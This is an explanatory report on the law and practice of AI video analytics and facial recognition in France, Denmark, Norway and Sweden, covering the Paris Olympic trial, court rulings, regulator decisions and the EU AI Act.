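Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics gave video analytics the kind of specific legal basis that CNIL had called for in 2022. According to the official evaluation report, Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), operators could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The cameras had to be at or near the venue, or on the public transport and roads leading to it.

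A government decree of 28 August 2023 listed the eight events that the software could flag:

- an abandoned object;
- the presence or use of a weapon;
- a person or vehicle moving against the normal direction;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a sudden crowd movement;
- an excessively dense crowd;
- the start of a fire.

The law prohibited face recognition, any other use of biometric data, and links to other personal data systems. It allowed software to report an abandoned suitcase but did not provide for searches for the owner, even without biometric data. This was one reason the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP cancelled tests planned for 2024. The tests, part of a European project, would have used software to find a bag's owner by clothing and general build.

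The software also had to work in real time, so the police could not use it to search recordings for a suspect. When someone appeared to have damaged optical cables at the Olympic site in Versailles, the Paris police doubted that they could legally use the software to identify the person. Officers watched the footage themselves and found that a marten had caused the damage.

Every alert went to a trained person, who decided what to do. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about an individual. Each use needed approval from the prefect, the state's local representative, who had to check that it was proportionate and could authorise it for at most a month. Operators normally had to inform the public in advance. People could ask to see their data or have it erased, but the decree removed their right to object. This dealt with a problem CNIL had raised in 2022,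 that a camera cannot skip people who object.

CNIL advised on the bill and on the decree authorising the software. Operators had to send CNIL a declaration of conformity before each use, and its president chose two members of the evaluation committee. CNIL also separately inspected the cameras used for the Games. But the prefect decided whether to allow a particular use. In its opinion on the bill, CNIL called even a trial a turning point that would help define the general role of these technologies.

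The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld Article 10 on 17 May 2023. *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026), a parliamentary report on a later bill, lists the safeguards on which the Council relied, including the ban on biometrics, human control, the one-month limit, and the restriction to serious threats to public order, which excluded risks to property. The Council added one condition, that a prefect must immediately end an authorisation when the reasons for it no longer apply. The law's wording was that the prefect "may" end it.

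### What the software detected

The state bought the software centrally. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP used software from Wintics, while Cannes, the only municipality to take part, used a program from Videtics. RATP connected 830 cameras in 48 stations during the Games, about 300 of them at a time. Cannes selected 17 of its 997 cameras. The programs did not learn from the footage they analysed, so operators could improve the results mainly by moving cameras and adjusting settings.

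| Event | Examples of results | The committee's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | RATP, Olympics: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false; SNCF, six events: 660 correct, 233 false | Generally satisfactory |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false | Generally satisfactory |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics: 305 correct, 41 false; Paris police, Paralympics: 401 alerts, 42 false | Generally satisfactory, but dependent on camera position |
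| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics: 42 correct, 151 false; SNCF, six events: 206 correct, 423 false | Very uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes only: many false alarms, fewer errors in later tests | Variable |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground | Paris police: abandoned after initial tests | Very unsatisfactory |

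Perspective caused many errors in detecting people in forbidden areas. A camera shows a flat picture, so the head and chest of someone standing on a platform may appear above the tracks. Fire detection reacted to car lights, illuminated signs and the glare of the rising sun on fountains. In Cannes, the software once classified a kerb as a fallen person.

Abandoned objects were difficult to detect because the software had to recognise an object and establish that nobody was with it. It reported benches, puddles and cleaning machines as abandoned, and missed bags when a stranger stood next to them. It also flagged people who were sitting still, especially homeless people. The committee rightly considered this more serious than the other mistakes, since an alert may lead a guard to question someone who has done nothing.

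During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects and considered 21 of them, or about 8%, relevant. Of the rest, 168 were false and 81 were correct but useless because the objects were cleaning equipment.

A low number of false alarms may reflect the software's settings more than its quality. Operators often set high thresholds to avoid disturbing their staff. RATP, for example, set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics.

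### Many alerts, few interventions

RATP received 2,085 alerts in the three main categories during the Olympics, including the false ones. It passed 14 of them to its security control room, so its staff had to look at about

2,085 ÷ 14 ≈ 149

alerts for each one that needed further attention.

The load was much heavier at the Cannes film festival, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days. That is about

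37,194 ÷ (13 × 24 × 60) ≈ 2

alerts a minute, day and night, for the one municipal police officer on each shift. Officers managed to process 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Later tests went better, after the city and Videtics had chosen cameras more carefully and raised the thresholds. At the Christmas market, officers went to check one reported weapon, which turned out to be a blunt katana that someone had won at the funfair.

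These numbers raise doubts about whether the rule that a person must always decide works in practice. The national human rights commission, CNCDH, warned in June 2024 that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations, so a human controller may end up merely carrying them out. An officer with 30 seconds per alert has little time to do more than follow the recommendation or ignore the alert.

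The Comité d'évaluation found extremely few interventions in dangerous situations that staff would have missed without the software. It counted one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, including three before the Games. It concluded that the software had limited but real operational value. The heavy police presence at the Games partly explains the low numbers, because officers were already in the areas the cameras covered. The software was more useful at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols. Alerts helped only if someone could reach the place quickly, and SNCF did not turn the software on in stations where a quick response was impossible.

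The evaluation has a more basic gap, because most operators did not check what the software had missed. If the software correctly reports eight people on the tracks and raises two false alarms, eight out of ten alerts are right, whether it missed two other people or 32. The committee had wanted staff to test the software by leaving bags or entering forbidden areas on purpose. RATP considered staging a crowd movement in a closed station but decided against it, because it was unsure whether a law meant for real events allowed this.

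The committee concluded that the trial had not infringed civil liberties, either in its design or in practice. It did find that the Paris police chief had published one authorisation late. On 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, the chief authorised the software for the start of the Olympics, but published the decision five days later, after use had begun. Until then, the authorisation was difficult to challenge in court.

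The committee also considered an alert's record of the time, camera and type of event to be personal data as long as the operator keeps the matching images. Once the operator deletes the images, the record is normally no longer personal data, except perhaps if the alert led to someone's arrest.

In a December 2024 survey of 1,005 people, 81% favoured cameras that use artificial intelligence to spot dangerous situations without recognising anyone, although 62% thought such cameras would make general surveillance commonplace. Only about one in five said they knew exactly what the Olympic trial involved. When asked how best to improve public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% investment in this technology.

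### Should the trial continue?

A report by the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, described the results as too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It gave several reasons to extend the trial, including the operators' unanimous support. A report by the Assemblée nationale also described a verdict as premature and supported an extension.

The trial nevertheless expired on 31 March 2025. Article 35 of a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in France provided for a new trial on the same terms, until 31 December 2027. According to Midy, Parliament was still examining the bill at the end of January 2026.

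There is a reasonable case for another trial, since the software seems most useful at ordinary events with fewer police, and operators improved their settings with practice. But the government had justified the first trial by the exceptional risks of the Games, where the software proved least useful. Civil liberties groups also feared that the trial was a first step towards more intrusive systems. The software could eventually be used on many cameras, as CNCDH's *Avis Surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) cites an estimate of 90,000 public-security cameras in France. A second trial would produce better evidence only if operators measured the events the software misses.

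### BriefCam and searches after the event

The Olympic law did not cover software that investigators run on recorded footage. In November 2023, the news site Disclose reported that interior ministry services and municipalities were using BriefCam software that included face recognition. The next month, CNIL decided to inspect four of the ministry's services. It also inspected eight municipalities that used this kind of software. It announced the results on 5 December 2024 in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo*.

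CNIL found no live analysis of street cameras by the police or gendarmerie for operational purposes, and no live face recognition. Since 2015, some investigators had used programs such as BriefCam to search recordings for a vehicle, an object or a person matching a description. This was lawful under the code of criminal procedure, which limits such searches to criminal investigation officers and requires a magistrate's authorisation in each case. The ministry had recognised only in 2023 that these rules applied. It had sent CNIL some of the required declarations years late and had never sent others, which CNIL ordered it to supply.

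A software update had given some services face recognition. The ministry's instructions prohibited its use, but the function remained available, and CNIL learned of one criminal investigation in which somebody had used it. CNIL ordered the ministry to remove or disable the function.

The municipalities used the software in three ways:

| Use by a municipality | CNIL's view |
|---|---|
| Live detection of apparent offences or unusual events, such as illegal parking or people gathering | Prohibited in principle |
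| Statistics, such as counts of pedestrians, lorries and bicycles | Allowed if the public receives enough information, which was not always the case |
| Searches of recordings at the request of judicial authorities | Allowed if necessary for the request and sufficiently secure |

CNIL found no use of face recognition by the municipalities, but it sent formal notices to six of the eight.

Whether a city may analyse footage, live or later, depends on who authorises the analysis and why. If burglars empty a shop at night, investigators can ask the city to search its recordings for a white van. Municipal police officers cannot run the same search on their own initiative, because they have no power to investigate crimes. The city also cannot use the software to scan live footage for white vans every night in case one belongs to burglars.

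Searching recordings later can still be intrusive, because the program analyses everyone in them to find one person and could reconstruct that person's route across a city. The main protection is that a crime has already happened and a magistrate has agreed to the search. Live analysis has neither limit, since it examines everyone before there is a suspect.

### A parked car outside a school in Nice

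Nice tested these rules with a use much less intrusive than looking for suspects. CNIL inspected the city on 5 April 2023. On 13 November 2024, it formally ordered Nice to submit an impact assessment for two kinds of software, "line crossing" and "intrusion zone", and to ask for CNIL's opinion. In that opinion, dated 15 May 2025, CNIL concluded that current law did not allow the city to use the "intrusion zone" software at school entrances. Nice asked the Conseil d'Etat to annul that part of the opinion.

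The Conseil d'État's *Commune de Nice* judgment of 30 January 2026 describes a system that continuously analysed images from street cameras. It detected vehicles parked illegally in front of schools during opening hours and alerted the municipal police. Its purpose was to prevent public disorder and, in particular, to keep the schools safe.

Nice argued that the law on street cameras already permitted software to detect cars blocking school entrances. Gosselin and Latombe (2023), in *Les enjeux de l'utilisation d'images de sécurité dans le domaine public*, list eleven purposes for which public authorities may install such cameras, including protecting public buildings and their surroundings and recording traffic offences. A car blocking a school entrance arguably concerns both. An officer could lawfully watch the same camera all morning, notice the car and send a patrol. The software would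 automate the watching, look for vehicles instead of people, and leave the decision to the police. It is hard to see why this narrower check should be unlawful if an officer may lawfully watch the whole street.

The Conseil d'Etat nevertheless rejected the city's case. The law allows cameras on public streets but does not mention algorithms. The court held that this omission does not authorise systematic, automated analysis of the images, and it found no other provision that does. Nice had also argued that its system was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, but the court considered this irrelevant. A low-risk classification affects the duties that apply to a system under the Act, but does not give a French city the power to use it.

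The court decided only that the city needed a law before using the software. It did not find that detecting parked cars seriously harms privacy, or weigh any such harm against the safety of the children. The requirement is strict for such a modest use, but there is a good reason for it. The Olympic decree shows that the same kind of function can detect either a vehicle or a person in a chosen area, so a city that could introduce the software for cars without a law might later need only to change the settings to apply it to people.

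### What the ruling means for other cities

Other French cities cannot justify live alerts from street cameras on the grounds that the cameras themselves are lawful. This applies to alerts about cars driving the wrong way, dumped rubbish and people gathering, as well as parking outside schools. A careful impact assessment or an officer who checks each alert is not enough to justify them either. The Dutch authority had taken a similar view of Enschede's phone sensors.

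Earlier French cases had mostly ended without an answer to this question. In December 2023, for example, an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'Etat rejected a request to stop a group of municipalities from using analysis software, but only because the matter was not urgent enough. Some authorities had apparently kept using such systems despite the doubts. The department of Loire-Atlantique installed one on the Saint-Nazaire bridge in June 2023 and went to court when the prefecture objected. The Nice ruling makes a challenge like the department's harder to win if the system relies on ordinary street cameras and no specific law covers it.

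The ruling does not affect later searches in criminal investigations, since the code of criminal procedure expressly regulates them. Its effect on statistics is less clear. In December 2024, CNIL accepted municipal counts of pedestrians and vehicles, and the Nice case concerned alerts to the police. But software that counts everyone on a market square also analyses images systematically and automatically. A city can still cite CNIL's position and the GDPR's special rules for statistics, but an opponent could now cite the court's broad wording.

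### Thieves and teenagers in shops

France's internal security code regulates security cameras in shops as well as the street cameras at issue in the Nice case, and retailers have faced similar limits. Veesion sells software that flags gestures suggesting theft. CNIL told the company that the software did not comply with the law, and on 21 June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'Etat refused Veesion's urgent application against that decision. The Olympic law did not authorise the software, because preventing shoplifting is unrelated to securing a large event.

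In January 2026, the law committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted a bill to authorise this kind of software. Midy, the bill's rapporteur, wanted to replace the original permanent permission with a trial limited to live analysis for preventing theft, without biometrics and with the prefect's approval. The committee largely followed the Olympic model, but the bill targets theft, while the Olympic law excluded risks to property. The Constitutional Council gave that exclusion as one reason for upholding the Olympic law in 2023, so supporters of a law against shoplifting would have to defend it without that argument.

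CNIL opposed age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops partly because of the right to object. It also considered them neither necessary nor proportionate, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Tobacconists must ask customers for proof that they are adults, even if they use a camera. A camera might remind a busy assistant to ask, but a message on the till could do the same without analysing the face of everyone who comes in, including people who are not buying tobacco.

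Video analytics was an inspection priority in CNIL's plan for 2022 to 2024, but not among its four priorities for 2025. CNIL carried out 323 inspections in 2025 and issued 143 formal notices and 83 sanctions. The fines totalled about 486.8 million euros, including 475 million that CNIL fined Google and the fashion retailer Shein for breaking cookie rules. CNIL also sanctioned 16 organisations for video surveillance of their employees.

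CNIL also reminded several municipalities with ordinary cameras that they must carry out an impact assessment if they use personal data on a large scale and have an especially large number of cameras for their population and area.

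## Nordic authorities, AI cameras and the EU AI Act, 2019 to 2026

CNIL and the French courts have required a specific law before a city can run live video analytics, while the Nordic authorities have mostly judged individual systems, with very different results. In 2019, the Danish authority let a football club compare every spectator's face with pictures of banned supporters. In 2023, the Norwegian authority published a study of software that hides people instead of recognising them, and in 2025 it called for a national ban on remote biometric identification. Sweden abolished its camera permits in April 2025, so its public bodies now have to decide for themselves whether their cameras are lawful.

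### A camera that hides people

Doorkeeper wants to sell camera surveillance that shows the operator less. It took part in the regulatory sandbox run by Datatilsynet, the Norwegian privacy authority, which works with companies there on the legal questions their new products raise. Datatilsynet published the results on 27 November 2023.

Datatilsynet's *Doorkeeper* describes software that finds faces, bodies, number plates, text and logos in the camera image and masks them in real time. The software is also meant to avoid continuous recording when none of the events the operator has defined in advance is taking place. The camera stores some files for a short time but deletes them automatically, and the operator normally cannot open them. The project examined the masking and two kinds of alert, one for fire and smoke and one for criminal activity.

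In 2016, Datatilsynet treated video analytics as a form of camera surveillance that needed a compelling purpose. Its main legal point in the later Doorkeeper project was that analytics designed to make surveillance less invasive may affect whether the surveillance is lawful. Masking helps a private operator relying on legitimate interests pass the balancing test, because the operator learns less about each person. The operator must still have a legitimate interest, and a public body would still need a task laid down in law.

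The sandbox conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval, so a shop that installs the system remains responsible for it.

### Is a masked picture anonymous?

A camera system that masks faces is still at least partly subject to the GDPR. The camera has to capture a clear picture before the software can find a face in it, and covering the face is itself processing of personal data. The authorities applied the same reasoning to phone addresses that a sensor deletes within seconds.

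The masked picture that reaches the operator could be anonymous, but only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in it. If the operator can remove the mask or fetch the clear files from the camera, it still has the means to identify them. Even a permanent mask still shows when and where a person was and how they moved. As with coded phone records, a regular routine can reveal who a grey shape is, although one shape among 400 in a station hall reveals very little.

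The software must also find nearly every face in nearly every frame. Take a camera that produces 25 frames a second and a person who stays in view for ten seconds, which makes 250 frames. If the software finds a face 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it covers the face in all the frames is

0.99^250 ≈ 8%.

Real errors tend to cluster, and software can carry a mask over from one frame to the next, so a good system should do better. But one clear frame may be enough to recognise someone.

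Doorkeeper can analyse and mask images inside the camera or on an external platform, and Datatilsynet discussed how this choice affects how intrusive the system is. If the camera does the processing, the unmasked images need not leave it. Using an external platform means sending them over a network to another computer, where more people could gain access to them. Datatilsynet also discussed security, including the need to fix vulnerabilities immediately and delete data once they have served their purpose.

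### When the operator may see a face

An operator who receives a smoke alert seldom needs to know who is in the picture, although a fire crew may need to see where people are. But a masked recording of a crime such as a burglary is of little use to the police, so the system needs a rule for lifting the mask.

Data minimisation and purpose limitation suggest a narrow rule for unmasking footage. A shop that installed a camera to detect burglaries may have good reason to see clear images of a burglary, from the relevant camera and for the relevant minutes. The rule would not allow it to unmask footage to find out which employee took a long break. A log of each unmasking would allow the shop, or an inspector, to check whether the rule was followed.

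Letting the software lift the mask at every alert would make privacy depend on the number of false alarms. If each of the 37,194 alerts at the Cannes film festival had shown a clear picture for 30 seconds, the operators would have had up to

37,194 × 30 seconds ≈ 310 hours

of clear video, or about 6% of the 5,304 hours that the festival's 17 cameras filmed in 13 days. It would be better for an employee to look at the masked picture first and lift the mask only if something appears to be wrong.

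Recording only during events can greatly reduce the amount of stored video. If footage is kept for 30 days, a camera that records continuously stores 720 hours, while one that records six two-minute events a day stores six hours. Datatilsynet expected that this could also make it easier to answer people who ask to see recordings of themselves, since there is less video to search. The rules on giving people their data are the same for Doorkeeper as for any other controller.

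Whether such analytics reduce intrusion overall depends on what they replace. A camera that masks its images is less intrusive than an ordinary one in the same place. Datatilsynet added that, because such functions exist, the security industry will have to examine more closely which personal data it needs. An operator that could do its job with masked images will find it harder to argue that unmasked ones are necessary, even if it never buys Doorkeeper's product.

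But a company that could justify ten ordinary cameras might feel able to justify 40 masked ones, some in places that had no camera before. People there would be under more surveillance, and a change of settings could remove the masks. Masking is therefore a good reason to change a camera that is already justified, but a weaker reason to install a new one.

### Face recognition at Brøndby's gates

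On 24 May 2019, Denmark's authority, also called Datatilsynet, gave the football club Brøndby IF permission to use automatic face recognition. The club, based near Copenhagen, wanted to stop banned supporters at its stadium gates. It planned to start in July, according to EDRi's *Danish DPA approves Automated Facial Recognition* (2019).

The system has to measure every spectator's face to find the few on the club's list, so it processes biometric data about thousands of people who are not on it. Unlike the hotel in the EDPB's example, Brøndby did not need everyone's consent, because it relied on another exception in Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers processing necessary for a substantial public interest. Datatilsynet's *Tilladelse til behandling af biometriske data ved brug af automatisk ansigtsgenkendelse* (2019) explains that under Danish law, a private organisation needs the authority's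 permission to use this exception.

The permission does not explain why keeping banned supporters out of a football match is a substantial public interest. Its nine conditions are more detailed:

- The club may use the system only at football matches of specified kinds at its stadium.
- It must have objective grounds for each ban, and the ban must be proportionate to the breach of the rules.
- It may not store data about people who do not match the list, and must delete data about those who do immediately after the match.
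- It must inform spectators, with signs or in another clear way, that it uses face recognition.
- It must encrypt the data and keep the cameras on a separate network that is not exposed to the internet.
- Only authorised employees may operate the software, with two-factor login, and the club must log manual searches.
- It must tell the authority about any changes to what it described in its application.

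The remaining protection comes from the person who checks a match. Assume that 20,000 people come to a game, five of them banned, and that the software finds four of the five but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other spectators. It will produce about 20 false matches and four correct ones, so only

4 ÷ 24 ≈ 17%

of the people it flags are actually banned. These error rates are invented, but the problem is real whenever a system searches a large crowd for a few people. An employee who trusted the software would turn away five innocent supporters for every banned one.

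### From one stadium to a league

Brøndby submitted two further requests to Datatilsynet in November 2022, and the authority granted both on 9 June 2023. *Brøndby IF har fået lov til udvidet brug af ansigtsgenkendelse* (Datatilsynet, 2023) gives more of the authority's reasoning than the original permission did.

Brøndby wanted to use mobile face recognition at away matches. Its bans covered all its games, but some banned supporters had got into other stadiums, where the club reported violence and vandalism. The authority considered that its reasons for the first permission applied to away matches as well. It also noted that away supporters stand in their own section and buy tickets separately, so the system would scan few or no home supporters. The club had to protect the mobile equipment against unauthorised access.

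Brøndby's other request was to use images from the stadium's surveillance cameras. Stewards often could not safely catch a rule-breaker in the middle of a crowd, so the club wanted to take the person's face from the video, add it to the recognition system and stop the person at the gate next time. The list, which had contained people the club had already banned, could now also include people it knew only by their faces.

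The authority found that the existing permission allowed this too. The Danish act on television surveillance requires operators to delete crime-prevention footage within 30 days, unless they need it longer to deal with a specific dispute. The authority thought that enforcing a ban could count as such a dispute. The club would then have to notify the person within the 30 days and provide a copy of the image on request.

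The club would probably struggle to notify someone it has not yet identified. If it knew the person's name and address, it could send the ban by post and would have less need for the surveillance image. The authority pointed out that the notification rule has no exceptions. The 30-day rule covers only pictures, so it does not apply if the club stores just a template of the face, even though the software uses that template to recognise the person.

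FC København, another club in the capital, began using face recognition at the start of 2025. It found 44 people who had broken the stadium rules in the first half of the year, according to Viaplay's *Superligaklubber får grønt lys til ansigtsgenkendelse*. That figure would be more useful if the club had also reported how many people the system flagged by mistake.

According to Chambers' *Sports Law 2026* (2026), the Danish authority granted a general authorisation for stadium security in September 2025. The league association, Divisionsforeningen, had applied on behalf of the clubs in October 2024. Viaplay reports that the permission covers all 12 clubs in the Superliga, the top division, but that the authority refused it for the second division because it was not necessary there for reasons of substantial public interest. The authority also refused permission for international matches at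 stadiums other than the two that already had it. Permission has grown from one stadium to a whole league, but the authority still does not grant it for every football match.

Divisionsforeningen's *Ansigtsgenkendelse implementeres på alle stadioner i 3F Superliga* (2026) announced on 4 February that 11 of the league's 12 stadiums would use facial recognition from the start of the spring season. Cameras at the entrances compare each spectator's face with pictures of banned people. If there is no match, the system deletes the biometric data after a few seconds. If there is a possible match, a steward decides whether the person can enter.

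A bill then before the Danish parliament would let the clubs share images with each other. Divisionsforeningen called this crucial for identifying troublemakers across stadiums, and wanted the police to add people who break the rules to the national hooligan register. A mistaken ban under the 2019 permission could exclude a supporter from Brøndby's matches, but with a shared list it could affect them at every ground in the league.

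### Sweden ends its camera permits

Sweden used to require public authorities and others that performed a task in the public interest, such as schools and hospitals, to get a permit before filming places open to the public. Most private companies did not need one. IMY took over the permits from the county boards in August 2018, and the requirement ended completely on 1 April 2025.

IMY's *Kamerabevakning och tillståndsprövning 2018–2025* (2026) counts 2,986 decisions, in which IMY granted 37% of the applications in full and 24% in part, and refused 8%. The rest ended in other ways, for example because the applicant did not need a permit. IMY was much stricter about streets and squares than about most other places:

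| | Granted in full | Granted in part | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 37% | 24% | 8% |
| Schools and preschools | 35% | 47% | 3% |
| Streets and squares | 32% | 29% | 33% |

IMY refused 35% of applications for streets and squares, compared with 12% overall, counting only the applications it granted or refused. Partial approvals often limited the hours or the area. The courts decided more cases about streets and squares than about any other kind of place, and the outcome matched IMY's position in 86% of all the camera cases.

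Public bodies must now make this assessment themselves, write down how they weighed their need for the camera against people's privacy, and keep a list of their cameras. According to IMY's *Nya kameraregler* (2025), slides for a September seminar, the list must give each camera's location, type of place and purpose, any sound recording or other special technology, and the date of the latest assessment. A public body must keep the entry for five years after it stops using the camera.

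IMY stressed that the reform did not make more surveillance lawful. A body that relies on a public task must identify a provision that is clear enough for the surveillance it plans. The provision need not mention cameras, but more sensitive surveillance requires a clearer one. A Swedish act of 2023 does mention cameras and allows municipalities to use them to help keep publicly accessible places safe and secure. Enschede had no comparable rule for its phone sensors, nor did Nice for its software.

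The Swedish provision still leaves questions about analytics. A municipality that has had assaults on a square at night could use the provision to justify a camera. IMY advises looking back no more than about three years, and night-time incidents mainly support filming at night. If the municipality adds software that flags people who loiter, the surveillance becomes more sensitive, and it is less certain that a general rule about cameras is clear enough. Counting daytime shoppers for the trade office is not a safety purpose and needs another legal basis.

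The impact assessment has also become more important. The old permit procedure counted as both the assessment and the consultation with IMY, but operators now have to check whether they must do either. IMY gives camera surveillance with intelligent video analytics or AI functions as an example that can require an assessment, because it combines systematic monitoring with new technology. Operators must disregard risk-reducing measures when deciding whether they need an assessment, so a Swedish buyer of masking software could not use the masks as a reason to skip it. The masks could still help afterwards, since IMY considers privacy-enhancing technology when deciding how much weight to give people's privacy in health care.

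Some operators may not do this well. In 2024, before the reform, IMY warned that applicants had often assessed privacy risks and proportionality poorly. It had usually accepted these weak assessments because it made its own when deciding on the permit. It also warned that some operators might lack a legal basis. IMY can still inspect operators and fine them, as when it fined the Stockholm education board 800,000 kronor for using about 50 cameras around the clock inside a school. But it does so only after the cameras have filmed people, and usually only if someone complains or IMY decides to investigate.

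In the same reform, Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, let law enforcement bodies film in more places. It also exempted the police and the security service from the balancing requirement for automatic number-plate recognition, so that they could use it throughout the country.

### The camera on a ticket inspector

A Stockholm case clarified when an operator must inform the people it observes, which matters for sensors as well as cameras. Storstockholms Lokaltrafik (SL), the city's public transport company, gave its ticket inspectors body cameras. The cameras recorded images and sound continuously during a shift and overwrote the recording after a short time unless someone saved it, according to *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026). IMY fined SL for several breaches of the GDPR, including giving passengers too little information.

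SL argued that it had not collected the data from the passengers, because they had not provided any. If it had collected the data indirectly, Article 14 of the GDPR would apply instead of Article 13. Article 13 requires a controller to inform people when it collects their data. Article 14 normally allows up to a month, and makes an exception if informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

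The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 18 December 2025 that Article 13 applies. Its press release on the case, *GDPR* (2025), explains that observing people counts as direct collection, even if they do not knowingly provide anything or take any action. Collection is indirect when the controller has no direct contact with the person and obtains the data from another source.

The Court allowed SL to put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest in an easily accessible place, as the EDPB had already recommended for video cameras. A sign at a station entrance or on the inspector's uniform might be enough for the most important information. Inspectors did not have to read out a privacy notice before checking a ticket. The Swedish Supreme Administrative Court, which had asked the question, then had to decide how the ruling affected the fine.

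The operative part of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026) concerns only body cameras worn by ticket inspectors, but the reasoning is broader. As long as the data are personal, a camera that counts people on a platform also observes them directly, and so does a WiFi sensor that receives signals from their phones. The French Conseil d'Etat had reached the same conclusion about JCDecaux's sensors in 2017. Operators can therefore hardly claim that they may inform passers-by later because the passers-by took no action to provide the data.

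### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use and risk. For cameras in public places, its strictest rule concerns the police. Since 2 February 2025, they may not use live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to find specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
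- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a suspect in a serious crime listed in the Act and punishable by at least four years in prison.

A national law must also allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In urgent cases, the police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. Looser rules apply to searching recorded images for a face. The prohibition does not bind Denmark in police matters because Denmark has opted out of EU cooperation in that field.

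The Act also prohibits systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Nobody may therefore use a camera to infer from people's faces who is Muslim or gay. The ban does not cover estimates of age or sex. It is also illegal to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or surveillance footage.

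The Act classes many other biometric systems as high-risk, including remote biometric identification outside the prohibition, such as private use. Their makers must manage risks, test the data and allow human oversight, and their users must monitor how the systems work. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

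One of the postponed rules could affect the Danish stadiums. It normally requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but the Danish clubs describe a check by one steward. Their gates seem likely to count as remote identification because the cameras compare everyone with a list. If they do, a club that buys a new system after the deadline will probably need a second person to confirm matches.

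### Why permission under the AI Act is not enough

A system that the AI Act allows may still be unlawful, because the Act and the GDPR apply side by side. The AI Act determines whether a type of system may be sold and used, and with what safeguards. The GDPR requires each organisation to justify its own processing of people's data. According to a recital in the AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other rules, and the Act should not normally serve as a legal basis for processing personal data.

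| Use of the cameras | AI Act | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A city counts people on a square without measuring faces | Normally not high-risk | A legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR |
| An advertising screen estimates viewers' age and sex from their faces | Not prohibited, but probably high-risk | A legal basis, which CNIL could not find for such advertising |
| A football club searches for banned supporters | Probably high-risk | A legal basis and an exception under Article 9 |
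| The police search a crowd live for a suspect | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | A national law, prior approval and compliance with the police data rules |

The city in the first row has almost no duties under the AI Act but could still be in the same position as Nice. Nice argued that its software was not high-risk, and the French court dismissed that argument as irrelevant. The delay until December 2027 gives the football club more time to meet the AI Act's requirements, but not the GDPR's.

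### Norway's proposed ban

Norway is not an EU member but adopts EU laws through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. The government therefore drafted a Norwegian act to implement the AI Act and asked for comments on it. Datatilsynet submitted its statement on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement*.

Norway's data protection authority recommended that the country adopt the whole AI Act, including parts that the EEA rules do not cover, so that people in Norway would have the same protection. MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025) reports that the authority also proposed a national ban on remote biometric identification and clearer rules on fines and supervision. The authority defined remote biometric identification as technology that aims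 to identify people "without their participation, usually at a distance", as translated in Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*.

The AI Act permits such a ban by allowing countries to adopt stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification. A good reason to adopt one is that the EU prohibition covers only live use by the police, with exceptions. It does not stop a shopping centre from recognising faces or the police from searching recorded footage. The GDPR and the police data rules restrict both, but only through exceptions that someone has to interpret in each case.

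Another argument for a ban is that people cannot change their faces the way phones can change their addresses, and a camera can read a face from across a square. A city with cameras everywhere could use facial recognition to reconstruct where anybody has been. People who know this might stay away from a demonstration or a clinic even if nobody ever looks them up. Permissions can also expand. Each extension of the Danish stadium system had a sensible reason, but in just over six years it grew from one club's gates to a whole league.

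Supporters of face recognition can use the same example. The Danish authority set detailed conditions, refused some applications and could change its terms. A complete ban would prevent a club from using face recognition to stop a violent fan at the gate, and could prevent the police from using it to search for an abducted child in a railway station. Guards with printed photographs can look for a few people, but they are slower and also make mistakes. Article 9 already prohibits most private face recognition, so opponents of a ban can argue that it would mainly remove the few uses with the strongest justification.

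The disagreement is partly about whether exceptions stay narrow. If they do, case-by-case permissions are better than a ban, because they make it possible to allow the search for the child and refuse the shopping centre. If exceptions tend to widen, a ban is safer in one respect, because a later government must openly change the law to undo it. The Danish experience gives more support to the view that exceptions widen, although the refusal for the second division shows that they do not always do so.

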